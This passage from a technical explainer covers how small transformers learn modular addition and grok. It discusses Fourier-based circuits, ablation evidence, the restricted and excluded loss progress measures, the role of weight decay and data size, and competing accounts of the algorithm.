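The team also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. The loss can rise even when the network still gives the right answer. In the worked sum, without frequency 52, the right answer still scores highest, at 4, but the next-highest answers score 3.24, so its lead falls from 2.41 to 0.76.

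### What the tests leave open

The ablations are stronger evidence for which signals carry the answer than for how the network produces them, because most of the ablations would give the same results for any method that put the same waves into the neurons. Researchers have since proposed other accounts of how the network does this. The description of the attention heads has some separate experimental support. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the function that sets the attention weights with a linear approximation, the loss fell slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

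Fuentes and colleagues tested how closely the middle step resembles exact multiplication. Combining two hands by the identities in step 2 is the same as multiplying two complex numbers. If b stays fixed and the point representing a moves around a tiny circle, exact multiplication produces another circle. The mainline model usually produced an ellipse instead. Depending on the frequency, the ellipse's long axis was typically 1.9 to 2.6 times its short axis, and the network also reversed the direction of travel at 1% to 21% of the points tested.

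This test uses inputs that never occur in the task, such as values between 50 and 51. Fuentes and colleagues consider their results consistent with the original account, which describes what the network computes for the 113 actual numbers. For those numbers, the network's errors are small enough that every answer is still correct. The identities therefore describe what the network achieves on real inputs, although it only approximates multiplication.

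A dispute over a related task is a more serious reason for caution. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that combine two successive rearrangements of objects, such as two shuffles of five cards. They concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Their evidence was also of four kinds: a pattern in the logits, look-up tables in the weights, matrix products in the neurons, and ablations.

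Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that put a given object in a given place, and the network identifies the answer from the cosets that contain it. They found that the logit pattern and the ablations fitted this account equally well. Except in one very simple case, they could not reproduce the look-up tables or the matrix products.

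To test their own account, the researchers looked for unusual predictions it made. One was that the network should improve if they replaced ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with the absolute value, which makes them positive. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. When they made the change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had overlooked some of the structure. They proposed a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee or saves no time. The program based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of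 five objects, and ran three times as fast as checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

The evidence for modular addition is more precise than in that dispute, because the ablations in the mainline model isolate the exact waves that the algorithm predicts. Even so, in a later comment on Nanda and Lieberum's post, Nanda wrote that the team did not fully understand some details of the model.

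### Other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed from the mainline model only in their random starting weights. All four learned the same method, but each used its own three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one case and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The predicted waves explained 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance in each direction of the neuron values. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

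They then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the form of regularization. In some runs they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off each neuron with a fixed probability during training. The last column shows how much of the variance in the logits is explained by a sum of cosines at the key frequencies.

| Networks | Key frequencies | Test loss | Variance explained |
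|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of pairs for training (6 networks) | 2–5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 63.9–99.0% |
| Two layers (5) | 3–5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.07 | 84.0–91.8% |
| Addition mod 53 (5) | 3–4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 88.5–98.2% |
| Addition mod 109 (5) | 4–5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 95.2–98.5% |
| Dropout, probability 0.5 (3) | 5–7 | under 10⁻⁸ to 0.02 | 86.1–89.4% |
| Dropout, probability 0.2 (3) | 8–9 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 71.3–74.2% |

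Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and conclude that every one that generalized uses some version of the algorithm. The best evidence comes from the networks trained mod 109, which the algorithm fits as well as it fits the mainline model. It fits the two-layer networks less closely, and three of those five had a test loss above 0.01.

One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, fits the conclusion poorly. Its two listed key frequencies, 38 and 41, explain only 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Two waves also don't explain such a low loss well, because with equal weights the closest wrong answers would score 1.85 against 2 for the right one. The network probably used other frequencies that were too weak for the team's selection method to detect.

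The evidence is weakest for the networks trained with dropout. Their embeddings are not sparse in the Fourier sense, so much of the first line of evidence is missing. With a dropout probability of 0.2, over a quarter of the variance in the logits is unexplained, although the networks get about 99.6% of sums right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to spread its computation over redundant parts because any neuron may be missing at a given step.

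In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found the algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and has no attention heads or ReLU. The network, trained on the same task mod 113, used six frequencies, and its output matrix had 12 significant directions, again two for each frequency. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy was still 100% with two gone, then fell to 87% with three, 28% with four and 6% with five. With all six removed, it was 0.9%, the same as guessing among 113 answers.

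The method also extends to multiplication through logarithms. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base. Mod 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined a transformer that had learned modular multiplication and found the same trigonometric mechanism operating on the exponents. With the numbers arranged by exponent, 496 of 512 neurons had over 85% of their Fourier content at a single frequency. In the ordinary order 0, 1, 2, 3, none did, so a researcher who applied the Fourier transform without reordering the numbers would not have seen the waves.

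## Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues based both progress measures on ablations that they first ran on the finished mainline model and then repeated at checkpoints throughout training. For restricted loss they kept only the key frequencies in a checkpoint's logits, and for excluded loss they removed those frequencies.

### The calculation

The two measures share every step except the third and the last:

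1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs, including those outside the training set, and record the 113 logits for each pair. This gives one 113 × 113 grid of numbers for each possible answer.
2. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each grid, which splits it into 12,769 terms.
3. For restricted loss, keep the constant and the key-frequency terms and set everything else to zero. For excluded loss, set the key-frequency terms to zero and keep everything else.
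4. Reverse the transform to get a new set of logits for every pair.
5. Calculate the cross-entropy loss from the new logits. For excluded loss, use only the training pairs.

Excluded loss is measured on the training pairs because a network can get them right either by memorising the answers or by using a general method, and its training loss is low in both cases. Removing the key waves should barely affect a network that relies on memorisation, because memorised answers should be spread thinly over all 12,769 terms, not concentrated in particular waves. A network that relies on the Fourier multiplication algorithm should lose almost all of its performance. This comparison would not work on held-out pairs, because memorisation doesn't help there and the loss is high for most of training anyway.

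### Which terms to keep

The paper describes the key-frequency terms in more than one way. It reports 20 large terms in the finished network's logits, four products of waves for each key frequency. When it removes everything else from the logits, it keeps 40 terms, which matches those 20 products plus the sines and cosines of a alone and b alone. Its definition of restricted loss also mentions 20 terms, but describes them as the ones corresponding to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), although there are only ten such waves, two for each frequency.

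The difference is in the waves that depend on a − b. The four products at one frequency can be recombined into cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)), cos(w(a−b)) and sin(w(a−b)). Only the waves in a + b help identify the answer. Pairs with the same sum have every possible difference, so a − b gives no information about a + b, and keeping the a − b waves can only add noise.

*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a replication with published code, used the strict version, keeping only the ten waves in a + b. This lowered the trained network's loss over all pairs from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Nanda and colleagues got 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ when they kept 40 terms. Both results are so close to zero that the choice of version makes no practical difference at the end of training. It could matter more at earlier checkpoints, when the output map may not yet cancel the waves in a − b that the neurons also produce.

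The strict version leaves only waves in a + b in the logits, so all 113 pairs with the same sum get identical logits. The training set contains about 34 of the 113 pairs for each sum, so restricted loss would be nearly the same on the training pairs as on all pairs, whatever the network had learned. Balcells found that the two losses were the same and took this as a sign that the key waves serve only the general solution, but the strict definition almost guarantees that result.

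The list of key frequencies affects restricted loss more than the choice of terms does. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measured restricted loss in networks that had learned modular addition and subtraction. It was about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for addition but 0.71 for subtraction, far above the subtraction network's ordinary loss, because that network also depended on several frequencies that had not qualified as key. A high restricted loss can therefore mean that the list is incomplete, even when the network has generalized.

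### An idealised example

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model in which a network's logits are a weighted sum of the outputs of a general circuit, which is right on every pair, and a memorizing circuit, which is right on the training pairs and confidently wrong on the rest. A similar model shows how restricted and excluded loss behave when a network gradually moves from memorization to a general method.

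Suppose that on every training pair, the general circuit raises the correct answer's logit by f relative to each of the 112 others, and memorization raises it by a further m. If the total lead is d, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−d)). Suppose also that the key-frequency terms contain all of the general circuit's contribution and none of memorization's. Then d is f + m for training loss, m for excluded loss, and f for restricted loss.

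| f (general) | m (memory) | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 1.88 | 2% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0007 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 8% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.0007 | 1.88 | 0.014 | 66% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | 100% |

Training loss is the same in every row, even though the network's method changes completely. Excluded loss rises from almost nothing to the loss of a uniform guess, while restricted loss falls from that level to almost nothing. Neither loss directly measures how much each method contributes. When memory's lead has fallen by a quarter, excluded loss is 20 times the training loss but still only 0.014, so the early rise is visible on a logarithmic scale but barely on a linear one.

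The last column also assumes that, on pairs outside the training set, memory adds an independent random number to the logit of every answer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation m. At the midpoint, the general circuit gives the right answer a lead of 6, but the largest of the random numbers added to the 112 wrong answers is typically about 15, so a wrong answer usually wins. Accuracy is 8%, even though the general circuit alone would get every pair right.

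Held-out loss also stays high, averaging about 31 in the first row and about 10 at the midpoint, which is twice the loss of a uniform guess. Restricted loss is only 0.245 at the midpoint because the calculation removes the noise from memorization along with its correct answers. Restricted loss can therefore improve well before test accuracy does, without any sudden change in the general circuit.

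Under the same assumption, excluded loss computed on held-out pairs would fall from about 31 to 4.73 as the network learned the general method, although the measure is supposed to rise. Without the general circuit, only noise would remain on those pairs, and the noise shrinks as memory does. Balcells describes excluded loss as covering the whole dataset, but the code correctly uses the training pairs.

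In a real network the two parts overlap, because the memorized part is partly a function of a + b. It raises the right answer's logit by 12 on the training pairs, which are 30% of all pairs. Restricting the logits to waves in a + b averages them over all pairs with the same sum, so the average boost to the right answer is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. This boost is shared among 56 frequencies, and only five of them are key frequencies, so a boost of about 0.3 remains. A network that had only memorized would therefore have a restricted loss of about 4.4, so a small drop below 4.73 is not by itself evidence of a general circuit. Excluded loss is less sensitive to the overlap, because removing the key frequencies reduces a lead of 12 by only 0.3.

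### Two supporting measures

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two measures calculated from the weights alone. One is the Gini coefficient, which here measures how unevenly a matrix spreads its weight over the Fourier components. For both the embedding matrix, W_E, and the neuron-to-logit map, W_L, they calculated the overall size of each Fourier component and then the Gini coefficient of those sizes.

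Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula. Sort the N sizes from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, and let C be their total. The coefficient is

1 − 2 × the sum over k of (c_k / C) × (N − k + ½) / N.

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the sizes are equal and approaches 1 as a few of them come to dominate. If a matrix used only 5 of 56 frequencies, all equally, its coefficient would be 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One criterion is that multiplying every size by the same factor should not change the measure. This is useful during training with weight decay, because a matrix that shrinks uniformly keeps the same coefficient.

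A high coefficient is consistent with the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which needs only a few frequencies, but networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout generalized without a high coefficient.

| Networks | Test loss | Gini coefficient of W_E | Gini coefficient of W_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (21) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.07 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.68–0.91 |
| Dropout, probability 0.5 (3) | under 10⁻⁸ to 0.02 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 |
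| Dropout, probability 0.2 (3) | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 |

Two of the dropout networks have the lowest test losses of all 27, yet their embeddings have coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26. An embedding filled with random numbers would score about 0.04, so these embeddings favour some frequencies, but much less than the others. A researcher who learned from the weight-decay networks to expect a coefficient above 0.5 would have missed every dropout network.

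The Gini coefficient doesn't reliably rank the weight-decay networks by test loss either. Among those with two layers, the network with the highest test loss (0.065) has a sparser embedding than the one with the lowest (about 10⁻⁶), with Gini coefficients of 0.66 and 0.59 respectively. The coefficient measures how concentrated the weights are in a few frequencies, which is only loosely related to how well the network adds.

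The other supporting measure is the sum of the squared weights (the square of the weight norm). Nanda and colleagues included it because weight decay should push it down once the training loss is close to zero. This sum can change without changing what the network computes. For example, doubling every weight in W_U and halving every weight in W_out leaves their product W_L unchanged, but if the two matrices started with equal sums of squares, their combined sum would more than double.

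### What the measures require

Calculating restricted or excluded loss requires a list of the network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found this list for each of the other networks they trained by applying a Fourier transform to the final W_L and keeping the frequencies with non-trivial magnitudes. The list differs between random initializations, so it can't be reused from one run to the next.

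In Balcells's replication, two of the mainline model's five key frequencies already appear as small peaks in the embedding after 200 epochs, and all five are visible after 7,000, before test loss starts to fall. But small peaks are much easier to recognize when one already knows which frequencies will matter, and even the fully trained model's embedding contains frequency 31, which the model doesn't use.

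Computing either loss also requires the network's logits on pairs outside the training set, because the two-dimensional Fourier transform works on the complete grid. Getting these logits does not require knowing the correct answers. However, the strict version uses the answers indirectly, because isolating the waves in a + b requires grouping unseen pairs by their sum, which is the same as grouping them by their correct answer.

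Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in a footnote. A researcher can remove each of the 56 frequencies separately rather than the key frequencies together, calculate the excluded loss each time, and take the highest result. This requires no list of key frequencies and works at any checkpoint. They report curves broadly similar to those for ordinary excluded loss but do not show them.

The maximum is a weaker signal because the remaining frequencies can still produce the right answer. In the finished mainline model, each group of neurons works at a single frequency. When Balcells removed the contribution of one group at a time, the loss rose to between 0.0002 and 0.024, depending on the frequency. Removing all ten key directions from the neuron values had raised it to 5.27. Even so, 0.024 is over 100,000 times the original loss, so the effect would be easy to see on a logarithmic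 scale.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) avoids the list in another way. For networks trained on addition mod 31, it ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first layer of weights, keeps or removes the top few from the input, and measures test accuracy. It then repeats the test 20 times per network with randomly drawn frequencies. This comparison would be useful to add to excluded loss because it separates the effect of removing important frequencies from the effect of removing any frequencies.

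The table below compares what each measure requires.

| Measure | Key frequencies of the finished network | Logits on unseen pairs | Knowledge that the network uses waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest excluded loss over 56 frequencies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gini coefficient | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of squared weights | No | No | No |

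With the maximum, researchers do not need a finished copy of the network being trained, but they still need to have understood a similar network first. A researcher who did not know that these networks use waves would have no reason to search the 56 frequencies. Other measures relax some of these requirements. For example, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses a Fourier fraction, which requires the whole grid of pairs but no key frequencies.

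## The three phases of training and what drives them

Nanda and colleagues used the progress measures to divide the mainline model's training into three phases, which they call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. After about epoch 14,000 the network is stable.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
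| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Gini coefficients | Nearly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is learning the training pairs without the key frequencies. After epoch 1,400 the two losses separate. The network still gets the training pairs right, but increasingly depends on those frequencies. Restricted loss starts to fall over the same period, so the key frequencies alone give better and better answers on pairs outside the training set. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the general circuit forms well before test loss falls, and that the sudden improvement comes when the network sheds the memorized solution.

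Two more of their plots support this. In the first, the amount of cos(w(a+b−c)) in the logits grows gradually for each of the five key frequencies. In the second, which measures accuracy instead of loss, the network restricted to the key frequencies generalizes before the full network does.

The curves do not show when the circuit is complete. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, and epoch 9,400 is only where test loss begins to drop. The plateau in excluded loss may also be misleading, because removing memorized answers should raise that loss. In the idealised example, excluded loss keeps rising until the memorized answers are gone, but the final increase, from 1.88 to 4.73, would look almost flat on a logarithmic scale.

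The other four random starting points gave curves of the same shape. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. The starting weights therefore affect how long this network takes to generalize more than how long it takes to memorize.

### The role of weight decay

At epoch 1,400 the network already gets every training pair right, so something other than training errors must drive the later changes. Nanda and colleagues argue that it is weight decay. At the mainline settings, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 1/3,000 of its size over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation.

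Cross-entropy always rewards larger logits and weight decay always penalizes larger weights, so any solution settles where the two balance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the Fourier circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights than memorization does, so training can lower the penalty by moving from memorization to the circuit. Consistent with this, the sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup.

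In the run without weight decay that the paper shows, the network never generalized and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

*Progress measures for grokking* is inconsistent about the effect of weight decay. The text says that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the averages that follow are about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 for 1.0 and 20,000 for 3.0. The first and last numbers were probably swapped, since a figure caption also says that less decay is slower. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found that, averaged over three runs, networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together took longer to reach 90% test accuracy on addition when weight decay was lower.

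| Weight decay | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never | – |

As weight decay falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the product in the last column changes little, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. A theorem in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) predicts this pattern, since under certain conditions it makes the delay inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the regularization strength. If the two figures from Nanda and colleagues are swapped back, they roughly fit the same rule.

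The rule fails when weight decay is too strong for the network to learn anything. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained 12,000-parameter models on addition mod 10. With no weight decay, 20% of runs grokked, compared with 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained on addition mod 31 failed to fit even the training data at a weight decay of 0.01.

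These thresholds do not carry over to other set-ups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best weight decay for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5,000 times that for a plain network trained with a simpler optimizer. A weight decay of 1 is therefore moderate for the mainline model but would be very large in some other set-ups.

### Other penalties on the weights

An ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100 and never saw grokking. They speculated that the penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires it to be spread over many. Dropout, which spreads computation across neurons, did produce grokking.

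The coefficients offer a simpler explanation. A network whose weights are all zero has a loss of 4.73. If the penalty is the plain sum of the weights' absolute values, then with a coefficient of 1, any network whose sum exceeds 4.73 has a higher total loss than the all-zero network, however good its answers are. The mainline architecture has over 220,000 weights, so even very small weights can add up to more than 4.73.

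Notsawo and colleagues used much weaker penalties and got grokking on addition mod 97, both with ℓ1 and with a penalty that favours low-rank matrices. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, which reuses their ℓ1 set-up, gives the coefficient as 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 1/200,000 of the smallest that Nanda and colleagues tried. The networks also differ, so the comparison is not clean, but Nanda and colleagues' result is weak evidence about ℓ1 penalties in general.

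### The role of data

Grokking also requires a limited training set. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three other tasks, including ordinary five-digit addition. With new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. When they restricted the addition task to 700 fixed examples and the other two to 512, the models grokked all three tasks.

Cleanup can't be the only source of sudden change, because the loss also dropped abruptly in the runs with fresh examples, where there was no fixed set to memorize and so no memorized noise to remove. In five-digit addition, the loss dropped separately for each digit of the answer. Nanda and colleagues think that each part of a circuit is nearly useless until the other parts exist, so training strengthens all of them slowly at first and then faster and faster. The relevant weights in the sparse parity theorem by Barak and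 colleagues grow in the same way.

Memorization also has to be easy. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of the usual 113. This made the training pairs harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularization.

### Competition between two circuits

Varma and colleagues turned the idea that generalization needs smaller weights into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They argue that grokking occurs if the network can learn both a memorizing circuit and a general one, and the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first because that is faster, and weight decay then shifts it towards the general circuit, which can produce the same logits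 with smaller weights.

Suppose each unit of lead for the right answer requires 2 units of squared weight if it comes from memorization and 1 unit if it comes from the general circuit. Shifting one unit of lead from memorization to the general circuit then leaves the training loss unchanged and reduces the weight penalty by 1. Weight decay keeps driving this shift until little or no memorization is left.

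Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new pair is one more thing to memorize. The general circuit already gets new pairs right, so it does not need to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, the network should keep memorizing however long it trains. Weight decay penalizes both circuits in the same way, so changing its strength should not change the critical size.

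Varma and colleagues tested the claim about efficiency on addition mod 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorize. They trained others on large training sets to get networks that relied on the general circuit, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the expected waves. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the general networks did not. The results varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

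The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued training them on part of it. If that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero. The change was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. They found the same reversal on other tasks. This is strong evidence for the theory because the networks lost the general circuit even though it was still right on every remaining example.

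Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six showed delayed generalization to middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it.

These results suggest that the networks Nanda and colleagues trained on too little data may have failed to generalize for different reasons. A 20% share of the table is about 2,550 pairs, well above the critical size, so that network should eventually have generalized, and 40,000 epochs were probably too few. A 10% share is about 1,280 pairs, which may be too few for the network ever to generalize. Researchers who want runs in which the ability never appears, to check a progress measure for false alarms, would need to know whether a network had too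 little data or too little training time.

In the modulus 53 runs, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, the networks never generalized with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such a small table can be memorized with such small weights that only stronger decay favors the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, stronger decay can only shorten the wait, so the runs with weaker decay should also generalize if they last long enough.

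Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that the choice of training pairs matters as well as their number. In their analysis, minimizing the weight-decay term only makes the embeddings of the numbers more evenly spaced, which is not enough for grokking. The network can answer a new pair only if the training set contains nearby pairs, so a badly distributed training set limits test accuracy. Their definition of "nearby" is open to question, because multiplying every number by 14 mod 113 moves neighbouring numbers 14 apart but leaves the addition task unchanged for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols.

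The efficiency theory explains why the general circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one, but it explains the timing less well. Varma and colleagues could not say why the general circuit takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

### Does the circuit grow out of memorization?

Both accounts so far treat memorization and the general circuit as separate and competing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe a closer relationship. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention heads on 75% of the sums mod 23, with a weight decay of 2.

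The inverse participation ratio measures how far each neuron concentrates on one frequency. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the neuron's Fourier amplitudes, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for a neuron with a single wave and 1/11 for one with eleven waves of equal amplitude.

During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different speeds. The one that becomes strongest tends to be the one that started out larger and whose input and output waves were better aligned. The result, which He and colleagues call a perturbed Fourier solution, fits the training pairs and already contains a rough version of the waves the finished network uses. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the strongest keeps growing, and test loss drops sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy rises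 slowly towards 100%.

In the mainline model, the weights shrink before test loss changes, but in the network He and colleagues studied, the overall size of the weights is still growing while test loss drops.

The set-up also makes the jump smaller. This network first adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically. With 75% of the pairs in the training set, about 72% of the held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs, and the network gets them right as soon as it has memorized the originals. Only the remaining 28% test whether it has generalized. He et al. found that it failed completely on those pairs at the end of memorization.

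Excluded loss rises only when the key waves are strong enough to affect the answers on the training pairs, so the waves may be present before the boundary at epoch 1,400. In the replication by Balcells, two of the mainline model's key frequencies were visible in the embedding after 200 epochs, in the middle of memorization. For the mainline model, "memorization first, circuit later" accurately describes what produces the right answers on the training pairs, but it is less accurate about when the circuit starts to grow.

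The two networks may also differ in what they have to remove. When He and colleagues trained theirs on the full table, it used all 11 possible frequencies, with each neuron specializing in one. Such a network has no short list of key frequencies, so most of the pruning happens inside neurons. A measure that keeps or removes whole frequencies from the logits might not detect this pruning.

### Grokking without weight decay

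Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since other researchers had already observed grokking without it. They suggest that ordinary training has a weaker bias in the same direction as weight decay, which adds to its effect.

Prieto and colleagues found a different reason why weight decay so often seems necessary. Once a network gets every training pair right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the logits, which changes no answers. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. When the right answer's logit leads by about 16, the terms for the wrong answers start to vanish from the softmax sum. The loss becomes exactly zero, and the right answer no longer produces a training signal. Prieto and colleagues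 call this Softmax Collapse.

They tested the idea on networks learning addition mod 113 without regularization. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while 16-bit precision made it happen sooner. They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With 40% of the pairs used for training, the network now grokked without regularization.

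In another experiment, networks were trained without the part of each training step that only scales up the logits. They generalized quickly, without the long period of overfitting. This suggests that much of the delay in ordinary training comes from steps that make the network more confident without changing its method.

These results weaken one inference from the original paper. Excluded loss stayed low in the run without weight decay, but that may be because training had stalled numerically, so it does not establish that the circuit needs weight decay to form. Nanda and colleagues had noticed a related problem when they calculated the loss less precisely. Many training signals rounded to zero, which could set off sudden instabilities known as slingshots.

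The later work also shows that the weights do not have to shrink. They grew substantially in the runs with the modified softmax, and Notsawo and colleagues found that their overall size increased under an ℓ1 penalty even as the network generalized. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* reports a parity task in which the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% for most of the plateau, although brief changes in weight decay during that time still affected how soon the network generalized.

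The general circuit can therefore come to dominate either by growing larger than the memorized noise or by remaining after the noise fades. "Cleanup" fits the mainline model, where the weights shrink sharply as test loss falls, but may be the wrong name for what happens in networks whose weights keep growing.

Weight decay may matter more for keeping the general solution than for finding it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalized late without weight decay, then stopped generalizing as training continued. In an otherwise identical run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed high.

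## Whether the measures survive a different account of the algorithm

Restricted and excluded loss assume that the trained network adds angles by multiplying waves. A few months after Nanda and colleagues published that claim, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described similar networks that get every sum right without that multiplication. It calls the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. If a network can use the pizza method while appearing to use the clock method, a measure based on the clock might track something the network isn't doing.

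### Adding by averaging

At each frequency, the pizza works as follows:

1. The network places a and b on a circle, at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)), exactly as the clock does.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. It uses absolute values to double the midpoint's angle, which gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).
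4. It compares the result with the position for each answer c, so the logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 mod 12, but their midpoint lies towards 9 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 6 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to give the same result at both ends of the line. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t|, where t is the angle of the midpoint, doesn't change if t moves by half a turn. This expression is also close to cos 2t. At 30°, for example, it is 0.37, while cos 2t is 0.5. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

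Unlike the clock, the method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their logits are small and easily obscured by noise.

### Which networks use which

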